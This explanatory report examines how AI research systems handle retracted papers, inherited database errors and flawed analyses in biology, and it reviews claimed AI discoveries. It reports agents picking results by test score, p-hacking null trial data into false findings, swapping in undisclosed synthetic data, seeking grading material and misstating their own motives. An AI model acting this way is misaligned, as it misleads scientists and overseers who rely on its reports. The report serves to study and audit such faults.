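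The overview questions most closely resemble how an AI scientist would encounter a retracted paper, because nobody would tell it that anything was wrong. Microsoft Copilot presented a retracted paper without a warning in two of the 15 topics, ChatGPT 5 in three and SciSpace in eight. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying it had been retracted counted as wrong.

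Retraction data seems to keep research tools from citing many retracted papers. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four such tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to the AI Incident Database, Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. In a repeat of the test that August, it cited five of the papers, according to beSpacific.

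Tools handle such data differently. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tested a range of tools that search before they answer on one famous retracted paper. Some flagged and explained the retraction, several summarised the paper without mentioning it had been retracted, and Scopus AI left the paper out. Tay wondered whether the test was too easy, because so many websites had discussed that paper.

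Search can also bring in new falsehoods. In early 2024, a Swedish team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian Magazine, and one of the papers stated that it was made up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that within weeks, chatbots were telling users the condition was real. New material usually takes longer than that to reach a model through training, so the chatbots probably found the papers by searching. The newspaper also describes a study in *The Lancet* in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated medical claims and the least reliable accepted more than half.

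Even an AI scientist that handled retractions perfectly would still absorb most of the errors in published biology. Journals almost never retract papers for leakage, and *Nature* took four years to retract the tumour microbe study. An AI scientist therefore needs some way to judge papers that carry no warning.

### Can models tell which findings will hold up?

Experienced biologists have some of this ability. Before the Brazilian laboratories began, 70 researchers estimated how likely each experiment was to replicate, and their estimates correlated with the strength of the eventual result, with a coefficient of 0.46. The estimates predicted that strength better than any feature of the original experiment that the organisers examined, such as the journal's impact factor or the number of citations.

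Language models have beaten scientists on a task that looks similar. In BrainBench, a 2024 test, both had to tell the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from a version with altered results. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that the models chose correctly 81% of the time and neuroscientists 63%. But the right answer in BrainBench is whatever the paper reported, whether or not it was true, so absorbing the literature's biases would help a model score well.

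Replication results are a better standard for checking predictions, but early attempts to predict them were discouraging. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models simulate participants in 14 behavioural studies, nine of which had replicated, and checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best model reached an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 77%. If the studies that replicated count as the positive cases, always predicting replication would score 78%. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that several systems built for this task in a large US research programme could not tell replicable claims from the rest.

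A public contest has since produced better results. The Center for Open Science, a US organisation that also co-led the cancer project, launched it in 2025. Teams used automated methods to estimate the probability that each of a set of claims about social behaviour or health would replicate. The organisers graded these estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

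In the first round, none of the ten teams beat the baseline of 0.25. The organisers then released the outcomes as training data, and all 15 teams in the second round beat it. Of the claims they rated in the top fifth, 78% replicated, against 33% of those in the bottom fifth. The third round used a different source of claims, and only eight of the 15 teams beat the baseline. The Center for Open Science still found a clear gap between the top and bottom fifths, at 61% and 29%, though these figures are rough because the round had only 41 claims. The contest suggests that published papers contain clues to whether a finding will replicate, at least in the social sciences, and that models need training on real outcomes before they can use those clues.

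Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, provide the nearest equivalent for laboratory biology. Their benchmark contains about 100,000 hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. For each one, a model receives up to 16 related experimental results and outputs the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a measurement withheld from the model. For hypotheses about links between genes and human traits, the answers come from a catalogue of published findings, but the rest come from two large sets of experiments on cancer cells.

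Two of the leading models of mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 74% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they do more than repeat the literature. But the probabilities they stated were badly off, which made their Brier scores no better than 0.25. Scale Labs' *SciPredict* similarly found that models were about as accurate as human experts when making predictions about experiments in the natural sciences, but could not distinguish their reliable predictions from their unreliable ones.

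Igoe and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were too low on average, whereas models that had simply inherited the literature's optimism should rate hypotheses as too likely to be true. This is only weak evidence against Chauhan's argument. Half of the hypotheses in the benchmark are true by design, but most combinations of drug and gene in the original data show no clear effect, so a low estimate may just reflect sensible background knowledge. The models also changed their estimates too much in response to each new result, which would be a problem in a literature full of exaggerated effects.

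Training on real outcomes helped here too. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3, a much smaller open model, on 32,000 hypotheses from each of three fields. The best version ranked hypotheses correctly 82% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.177. When they trained it on two fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities were still at about the right level, but it lost most of its ability to rank the hypotheses. It had evidently learned facts about each field more than how to judge evidence in general. Few fields have tens of thousands of measured outcomes to train on, and the cancer project took years to produce 158.

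### Copied labels: the enzymes of *E. coli*

Enzymes are a well-documented example of what a model can absorb from its training data. Biologists classify them by a four-part code, the EC number, which runs from the general type of reaction to the exact molecules involved. UniProt is the most widely used database of protein functions, but experiments support only a small share of its entries, with estimates ranging from less than 0.5% to 15%. Software filled in most of the rest by copying functions from similar proteins.

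Copying a functional label from one protein to a related one works well unless the two have evolved different functions. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting errors affect up to 80% of the members of some protein families and have become more common over time.

An earlier team had trained a deep-learning model called DeepECTransformer on UniProt and used it to assign full EC numbers to 453 proteins of unknown function from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The team tested three of the predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three enzymes worked as predicted. Working out the function of one such protein usually takes years, so this looked like a breakthrough. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues went through all 453 predictions by hand:

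| Result | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 |
| Consistent with UniProt, but less precise | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| A common label repeated for proteins it does not fit | 126 |

The last two rows make up 54% of the total. In 121 cases the model correctly gave the exact EC number in UniProt, but 87% of those labels were already in the version of UniProt it had trained on. This ordinary leakage between training and test data made existing knowledge look like discovery.

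Some of the errors would have been obvious to a specialist. The model labelled one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a molecule *E. coli* does not produce. It labelled 12 others as histidine kinases, a very common type of bacterial enzyme, although none of them resembles one and experiments had already shown that eight of them have other functions.

The laboratory tests did not settle whether all three predictions were right. The model predicted that one of the proteins, YciO, did the same job as TsaC, an enzyme in the same family. YciO did that job in a test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC, and experiments had shown that it does not do it in living bacteria. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think the weak activity may be left over from a common ancestor. They accepted the prediction for the second protein and judged the third uncertain.

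Only part of this is strictly inheritance. The model reproduced labels from its training data and defaulted to the most common ones when it had little other evidence. An analysis of its wrong predictions supports this explanation, because no part of the protein's sequence stood out as the reason for them. But the critique does not show that the model copied many false labels from UniProt, and most of the errors seem to be its own. In *Predicting protein function by machine learning on amino acid sequences*, Al-Shahib, Breitling and Gilbert (2007) had warned of one likely cause of such errors. Proteins with known functions differ systematically from those without, so rules learned from the first group may not apply to the second.

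The published literature also exposed the errors. DeepECTransformer had access only to sequences and labels, but an AI scientist that could read the papers on *E. coli* might have rejected the mycothiol prediction immediately. Cutting such a system off from the literature to protect it from false findings would remove one of the best ways to catch its mistakes.

### Ideas and evidence

The harm from an inherited error depends on how researchers use the output. *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) distinguishes AI output used as an idea to test from output used as data. Burger's rule is to consider the worst case and use a tool only in ways that would not turn an undetected error into a false discovery.

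Ideas pass this test easily. If a model suggests 50 candidate drugs and all of them are useless, the laboratory loses time and money, much as it would from following a bad hunch or a paper that was later retracted. The laboratory still has to test each suggestion by experiment before publishing a claim about it.

Generated data carry more risk because they can replace the experiment. Researchers already use AI to fill in missing measurements, and they may soon use it to generate control samples. Burger argues that this is fairly safe if the generated data serve only as the background against which researchers look for an effect. Errors should then make the background more varied and real effects harder to see, so researchers might miss a real effect but would be unlikely to report a false one.

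That argument holds only if the errors add variation, but the models of gene changes tended to reduce it by predicting something close to the average. For example, a study might compare two groups of 20 patients that do not really differ, with half of the measurements in each group missing. If a model fills each gap with the average for that patient's group, the group averages stay the same, but the data look less scattered and seem to come from twice as many patients as were measured. A standard test that should give a false positive 5% of the time will then give one about a third of the time. This is an extreme case, since a real generative model would add some variation, but any model that adds too little will also produce too many false positives.

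Burger told Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, that the usual problem is subtler than a fabricated dataset. Real measurements pass through many processing steps, and a generative tool used in one of them may strengthen or distort a signal. A researcher who sees only the final table would have trouble noticing. The teams that downloaded the tumour microbe data had the same trouble.

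Such errors can also outlast the study that produced them. Chauhan describes a loop in which AI-generated claims enter the literature and become training data for later systems. The prediction about YciO could fall on either side of Burger's line. A biochemist who treats it as a hypothesis can test it in living bacteria and drop it. If a database lists it as the protein's function, software will copy it to YciO's relatives in other species, and the next model will train on all of these entries as if they were measurements.

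## Do AI scientists make the same mistakes when they run the analysis?

Even with sound data and reliable papers, an AI scientist can reach a false result by analysing the data badly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) is the most direct test of this. It examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can turn a task description into a finished paper without human help. Both systems date from early 2025 and do machine-learning research, not biology, so the results show what kinds of mistake such systems can make, but not how often current systems make them.

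### An invented task

Luo and colleagues invented a task for the test, because the language models inside the two systems might have learned in training how to score well on a well-known dataset. Each case is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each row. For example, it might accept only rows that contain exactly three triangles and have a red symbol in fourth place. The AI scientist has to build a model that learns from examples to predict which rows the rule accepts. Luo and colleagues controlled the rule, the difficulty and the labels, so they could change one thing at a time and see whether the system's behaviour changed.

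They first tested whether the systems would choose easy benchmarks. They made 20 versions of the task at five levels of difficulty, gave each a meaningless five-letter name and shuffled the list for every run. A "best previous score" appeared next to each name and was higher for the easier versions. The system had to choose four versions before it ran any experiments.

Agent Laboratory chose benchmarks in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list. It did much the same when the list gave no previous scores. This is careless, but it doesn't favour easy benchmarks, because the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 named its benchmarks in only 350 of 1,000 research plans. In those plans, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of the five levels, compared with 18% when it was given no previous scores. Choosing easy benchmarks raises a method's accuracy, but not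 necessarily its lead over earlier work, because high previous scores are harder to beat.

To test how AI scientists choose a measure, Luo and colleagues invented two equally reasonable kinds of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. They then mislabelled 30% of the test rows that had all four colours, which lowers the colour-weighted score more than the shape-weighted one. In other runs they did the same with shapes. A system that picked flattering measures would switch to whichever score was higher.

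Which scores Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on the order in which the instructions listed them. When the shape-weighted score came first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that score was at a disadvantage. When the colour-weighted score came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and left out the disadvantaged one in the other three. The AI Scientist v2 reported both scores in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 runs (40%), it reported neither of the requested scores and substituted something else, such as a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse.

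### Data replaced without notice

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues reversed the labels of a random 20% or 30% of cases, either in all the data or only in the test set and the validation set (the data used to compare models during development). If a model has learned the rule perfectly, its predictions will differ from every reversed label, so it can score at most 80% or 70%. A model trained on the test set can memorise the reversed labels and score higher. A score well above these limits therefore suggests that the test answers have leaked into training.

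Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. Six of the 40 scores were still above the ceiling, one from Agent Laboratory and five from The AI Scientist v2, which reported 100% accuracy three times. This happened because the systems had used only part of the data they were given or had replaced it with an artificial dataset they generated. Agent Laboratory also used artificial data in a run that scored below the ceiling, and the reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping. Agent Laboratory's papers did not disclose the use of partial or artificial data, and The AI Scientist v2's papers did not always disclose it.

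This can mislead readers as much as leakage can. It is like testing a gene signature on simulated patients and publishing the score as if it came from real ones.

The absence of leakage is only limited evidence that the systems avoid it. Luo and colleagues had already divided the data into training, validation and test sets, so the systems did not have to work out a fair split. The data also had 20,000 training cases and only a few kinds of symbol. Choosing features on all the data, the mistake behind the noise signature, would therefore hardly have raised the score, and the test would have missed it.

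### Choosing the winner by its test score

Both systems run several versions of an experiment and use a language model to choose which version to develop further or report. The model's input includes the plan, the code and the results, often with the score on the test set. Luo and colleagues wanted to know how much that score influenced the choice.

They collected 20 projects and took five versions from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then copied each set and reversed only the test scores in the copies, so the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Each system judged the original and altered sets 200 times.

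| Version chosen | Test scores | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | Original | 78.5% | 82% |
| | Reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | Original | 1% | 0% |
| | Reversed | 10% | 49% |

The sets differed only in their test scores, so the scores must have caused the change. The AI Scientist v2 engaged in post-hoc selection about half the time, choosing the version with the highest test score even though that version was the worst by every other measure.

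### The best of fifty methods

Suppose an AI scientist tries 50 equally good methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on a test set of 200 cases. Chance alone makes each score vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points. If the methods make their errors independently, the best of 50 scores will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations above the true value:

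70% + 2.25 × 3.2% ≈ 77%

A paper that reports only the winner will overstate its accuracy by seven points and may also claim that it beats the other 49, although all 50 are equally good. The overstatement grows with the number of methods and shrinks with the size of the test set:

| Methods tried | Best score on 200 cases | Best score on 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 75% | 72% |
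| 50 | 77% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 73% |

On the 10,000 test cases that Luo and colleagues provided, the best of 50 would score only about 71%. Picking the best score inflates results far more in omics, where a test set may contain a few dozen patients.

Real methods usually fail on many of the same cases, which reduces the effect. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 50 would reach about 75%. The remedy is to choose the winner on the validation set and use the test set once, at the end. The winner's validation score would still be too high, but its test score would average 70%.

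Cheap analysis makes the problem worse because it removes a practical limit on the number of attempts. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents redo the computational work of published biology studies, at an average of 6.8 hours and $43 per attempt. At that price, a laboratory could run 50 attempts for $2,150 and publish the most impressive one.

### Newer models asked for a finding

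Models from late 2026 still select results post hoc. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a trial of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured at six and 12 months. The researchers asked AI agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explore the data.

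An agent that fixed its analysis in advance would have found a statistically significant effect about 5% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol reported one in 88% and the smaller GPT-6-Luna in 98%. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's chosen analyses on new simulated data, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. The analyses were sound, and the false findings came from choosing among them after seeing the results.

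Opus, Sonnet and Sol typically ran 300 to 400 tests, by their own count, before reporting a finding. About 17 of 350 tests would be significant by chance alone, so an agent looking for a significant result will nearly always have some to choose from.

The agents had some excuse, since the prompt asked for a compelling finding, not a test of one hypothesis. It also asked them to discuss how exploratory the finding was, and Opus, Sonnet and Sol nearly always adjusted their significant results for the number of tests. But no agent used the adjusted figure as its headline result, and the opening of the report included that figure for only 7% to 25% of the significant findings. A later AI scientist that read only the summary would take the unadjusted figure as the result.

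The behaviour also depends on the task. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from a well-known study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling result. Sonnet declined to select one on that basis, explaining that reporting the most significant of about 30 results would overstate the evidence. The significance of a result did not measurably affect its choice of analysis, even after the researchers disguised the data's origin. Yet the same model reported false effects in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one dataset does not reliably predict good behaviour on another.

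These were social-science data, with 18 results to look through. An omics dataset would offer an agent thousands.

### Agents on biological data

BixBench was an early test of AI agents on realistic biological analysis. According to *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), each task combines a hypothesis or finding with the data, analysis code, conclusions and gradable questions. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) counts 54 such tasks in version 1.5, in areas such as RNA sequencing and genomic variants. Leading models now solve most of the benchmark, and researchers have moved on to longer, less structured problems.

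BixBench3 tests AI agents on 20 published studies, most of them measuring gene activity. For each study, the agent receives the raw data and a description of the methods, and has to produce results such as tables of genes whose activity changed, 138 in total. Koch and colleagues compared these with the published versions. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced about 48% of the results closely enough to preserve their biological meaning. Scores averaged 0.10 on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data, compared with 0.36 on smaller ones.

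Some of the failures resembled those in the invented task. A language model that reviewed the runs found that some agents had analysed fewer samples than instructed, or had filled in dummy values instead of calculating real ones from the data. Both faults were more common in the lowest-scoring attempts. Agents in other evaluations in 2026 have sought out grading material. Koch and colleagues blocked access to the original papers and their processed data.

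BixBench3 can't show whether an agent would design a sound study, because it prescribes the methods. It also treats the published result as the right answer, so it inherits any errors in the original papers, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that corrected such an error could lose marks. Developers who trained agents to raise this score would reward them for reproducing mistakes as well as sound results.

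Li and Ho (2026), in *GeneBench-Pro*, avoided this difficulty by simulating the data for 129 problems in genetics and related fields, so they knew the right answers. The agent receives messy files and a question, with almost no guidance on method. It has to make three to 13 decisions, typically six, and a wrong choice at any of them leads to a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16.0%. Progress has been fast. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored below 5% when the company began building the original, easier version.

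These pass rates look worse than the agents' individual decisions, because there is no partial credit. If a problem has six decisions and a model gets each one right 81% of the time, independently of the others, it will solve

0.81⁶ ≈ 28%

of such problems. For a scientist who needs the final answer, though, the lower figure is the one that counts.

Li and Ho found that agents often noticed a fault in the data but did not change the analysis enough to deal with it. In one problem, the agent had to estimate how a gene variant affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of that protein, two of which disagreed with the others. GPT-5.5 removed some faulty calibration runs but averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the same runs, checked each fragment separately and left out the two that disagreed. An agent with GPT-5.5's weakness might detect a batch effect,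 mention it in the report and still publish a result that depends on it.

Neither BixBench3 nor GeneBench-Pro separately scores whether an agent splits biological data correctly without being told to. A direct test would give agents a table with several samples from each patient, or with families of related proteins, and ask for a predictive model without mentioning that the samples or proteins are related. The protein task would be hard even for an agent that knew about similarity-based splits, because standard clustering left close relatives on both sides of the split in the peptide study by Lavertu and colleagues.

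The closest evidence comes from general machine learning, not biology. *SemPipes* (2026) reports data leakage in several analysis programs written by AI agents. A brief check of two systems, AIDE and CatDB, found that both tended to reproduce leakage from code shared on Kaggle, a website for predictive modeling competitions. This is a direct example of inheriting faulty methods, but the check was not systematic and gives no error rate. The researchers also tried to include tasks on single-cell data, but AIDE and another agent repeatedly failed to load the files.

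### Auditing from the paper, the logs and the code

Post-hoc selection and undisclosed changes to the data are hard to see in a finished paper, so Luo and colleagues tested how much more an auditor could find with the system's logs and code. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 AI-generated projects, half of which had the fault. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

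| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% |
| Misuse of measures | 49% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the papers alone were nearly useless to this auditor. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for any research done by an AI scientist.

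An accuracy of 74% is still too low for automatic decisions. With the logs and code, the auditor caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were faulty, only about 22% of the projects it flagged would have a fault. The leakage figure also comes from errors that Luo and colleagues planted by hand, because the systems had produced none. Natural errors may be harder to spot. A stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably do better.

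The motives an agent states in its logs are also weaker evidence than the record of what it ran. In another test by Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare. It described its further analyses as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", then chose the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. To measure how far the results had influenced this choice, the researchers reran the agent on 1,000 random portions of the data. When the original analysis looked at least as significant as it had the first time, the agent chose it about 2.4 times as often as usual.

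This replay method does not depend on the agent's explanations, and it can also correct the result. In the simulated trials, it cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5%, but this took 640 reruns for each finding. It also misses some real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the job programme a modest real effect on employment, the corrected results detected it in about 50% of trials, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. The method assumes that each analysis is valid, so it would not catch a batch effect or leakage between training and test data.

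Developers can also prevent some of these faults when they build the system. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) proposes software that blocks certain leaky steps, on the grounds that language models now write analysis programs faster than people can review them. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that never sees its scores on the private test data, whereas the judges in Luo and colleagues' experiment often saw test scores. A separate part of the program, which the agent cannot edit, calculates the scores and records every tool the agent uses, so an auditor need not rely on the agent's account of what it ran.

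## Have the discoveries that AI scientists claim in biology held up?

Logs and code can show how an AI scientist reached a result, but a discovery also has to be true and new. Since 2025, several companies have announced discoveries in biology that they credit wholly or partly to AI systems. Most of the laboratory results are probably real. It is less clear how many of the ideas were new, how much of the work humans did, and how often the same systems fail.

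### Google's AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. *Towards an AI co-scientist*, a preprint by Juraj Gottweis and colleagues, describes a group of agents that run on the language model Gemini 2.0. After a scientist writes a research goal, some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, others criticise the hypotheses, and a tournament ranks them by comparing them in pairs. The system also suggests experiments, which people carry out.

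Its best-known result concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and spread by packing themselves into virus-like particles. The same elements turn up in distantly related bacteria, which was puzzling because phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, usually infect only a narrow range of hosts. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found the explanation but not yet published it. The element builds its own particle head and attaches tails from different phages. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a new tail can carry the element into a new species.

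Penadés gave the co-scientist a short document with the question and some background. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the top-ranked one was that the elements use tails from different phages. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. The Imperial team's experiments, which *Cell* published later in 2025, support the hypothesis.

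But the co-scientist had received a large clue. New Scientist reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper from Penadés's group, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, which had already shown that these elements make their own heads and take their tails from phages. The remaining step was to propose that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

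### Prior publication as leakage

Data leakage gives a model information that it would not have in real use. For an AI scientist that is claimed to discover new things, real use means working on questions that nobody has answered. If the answer is in its training data, in the documents its users supply or in the papers it finds by searching, the test measures recall or reading. Even a correct hypothesis is then no evidence that the system can produce another one without such help.

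A clue short of the full answer weakens the evidence too, and a hypothetical case shows by how much. Suppose a system is equally likely to be a "discoverer", which would find the right mechanism 90% of the time, or a "recombiner", which can only take the obvious next step from what it has read. Without the clue, the recombiner would succeed 2% of the time, and with the clue 50%. After one correct answer, the probability that the system is a discoverer is

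without the clue: 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.02) ≈ 98%

with the clue: 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.50) ≈ 64%

The percentages are invented, and no one knows how likely a recombiner would have been to guess the mechanism after reading the 2023 paper. Repeating the test many times with and without that paper would give a rough estimate.

Recombining published facts can itself be valuable. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that fish oil was reported to make blood less viscous in some papers, while others linked viscous blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold. No one seemed to have connected the two findings, and a small clinical trial later gave some support to the idea that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. An AI scientist that made many such connections would be useful, but it would depend on the published findings being right.

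Information about the answer can also leak through the question. Penadés knew the answer when he wrote his document, so he knew which puzzle had a solution and which background was relevant. A scientist facing an unsolved problem knows neither. A fairer test would use a question written before anyone knew the answer, and a system that could read only what was available at the time.

### Old drugs for leukaemia, liver scarring and blindness

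Gottweis and colleagues also asked the co-scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists reviewed the suggestions and chose some to test on leukaemia cells. Three of the five drugs that already had some supporting evidence inhibited the cells. Of the three that the team considered new for this disease, only KIRA6, an experimental compound, inhibited them.

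That result supports the choice of compound more than the reason for it. The co-scientist proposed KIRA6 because it blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. But Mahameed and colleagues had reported in 2019 that KIRA6 also strongly inhibits KIT, a growth-signal protein involved in some leukaemias. Measuring only how many cells survive can't show which effect was responsible.

Gary Peltz at Stanford University used the co-scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three types of drug that alter how cells package or read their DNA. Two of the three reduced scarring in organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Peltz had added two choices of his own, and neither worked. This comparison with an expert is useful but very small. The ideas were also not all new, as Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology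 company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, gave its system Robin a larger share of the work. *Robin*, a May 2025 preprint by Ali Ghareeb and colleagues, describes a search for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. A layer of cells behind the retina clears away worn-out pieces of light-sensing cells. Robin read the literature and proposed drugs that might make this layer clear debris faster.

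People tested ten of the suggestions on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the data. Y-27632, a compound that inhibits the enzyme ROCK, increased the uptake of debris. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells and found increased activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats. In a second round of tests, ripasudil performed best. It is a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. According to the preprint, Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans, data analyses and figures in the main text, and people did the laboratory work.

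Ghareeb and colleagues said no one had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. That narrow claim may be true, but the broader idea of targeting ROCK in macular degeneration was not new. In 2015, Zandi and colleagues linked ROCK to the disease and reported that blocking one form of ROCK reduced abnormal blood vessels, a feature of wet macular degeneration, in the eyes of mice. In 2016, Croze and colleagues showed that ROCK inhibitors help the same type of retinal cell attach, multiply and close wounds. The preprint by Ghareeb and colleagues also includes no tests of ripasudil in animals or patients with the dry form, so it offers only a candidate drug.

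The projects' own laboratories or collaborating ones ran all these experiments, and none of the original reports included a repeat by an unconnected group. The experiments were also too small to show how reliable the systems are. For each result, the table gives the range of true success rates that fits it reasonably well. At the lowest rate in the range, a result at least as good as the one reported would occur only 5% of the time, and at the highest rate, a result as poor or worse would occur only 5% of the time.

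| Suggestions that worked | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (new leukaemia drugs) | 2% to 86% |
| 2 of 3 (liver fibrosis) | 14% to 98% |
| 3 of 5 (leukaemia drugs with earlier evidence) | 19% to 92% |
| 30 of 50 (hypothetical) | 47% to 72% |

Two successes out of three could come from a system that is usually wrong or one that is almost always right. These ranges are also too high for the systems' output as a whole, because specialists chose the leukaemia drugs from a longer list. The success rate of suggestions that experts approved is little guide to the success rate of those they rejected.

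### How accurate are the statements of Kosmos?

*Kosmos*, a November 2025 preprint by Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, describes a system of the same name from Edison Scientific, FutureHouse's commercial spin-out, and includes a direct measurement of its accuracy. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal. For up to 12 hours, agents alternate between analysing the data and reading papers, sharing their findings through a common record. In an average run, Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code. Each statement in its report is easier to check because it links to the code or paper behind it.

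Outside scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure depended on the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Syntheses that interpret the evidence | 57.9% |

A discovery normally depends on the least accurate type. Suppose a conclusion needs one statement of each type to be right, and errors occur independently. The probability that all three are right is

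0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579 ≈ 41%

The figure for syntheses is also rough because, judging by the percentages, the scientists checked only 19 of them. By the standard used for the drug tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 77%. The 79.4% average is therefore a poor guide to whether Kosmos's main conclusions are right.

Mitchener and colleagues presented seven discoveries by Kosmos in fields from neuroscience to materials science. Three matched earlier human findings that were unpublished or available only as preprints. Kosmos had not opened those manuscripts during its runs, which rules out the most obvious leak. But as with Penadés's question, the people who supplied the data had reason to think it contained a finding. Mitchener and colleagues described the other four discoveries as new. One was a genetic analysis suggesting that higher blood levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce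 scarring of the heart muscle. Such an analysis can point to a cause, but confirming it would take an experiment.

Edison Scientific acknowledged in its announcement that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that the company often runs it several times on the same goal. Repeated runs are sensible for exploration, but publishing only the best one is post-hoc selection. Readers can better judge seven good results if they also know how many runs produced nothing worth reporting.

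### 950 agents and a repeating pattern

The most disputed claim came from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on 23 September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* credited the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery involved reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that bacteria often use to defend themselves against phages.

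Biologists usually search large sequence databases with software that sorts proteins by features chosen in advance, so they miss anything unusual that no one thought to include. An expert reading the DNA directly may notice it, but no one can read billions of sequences. In the Anthropic technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of this reading.

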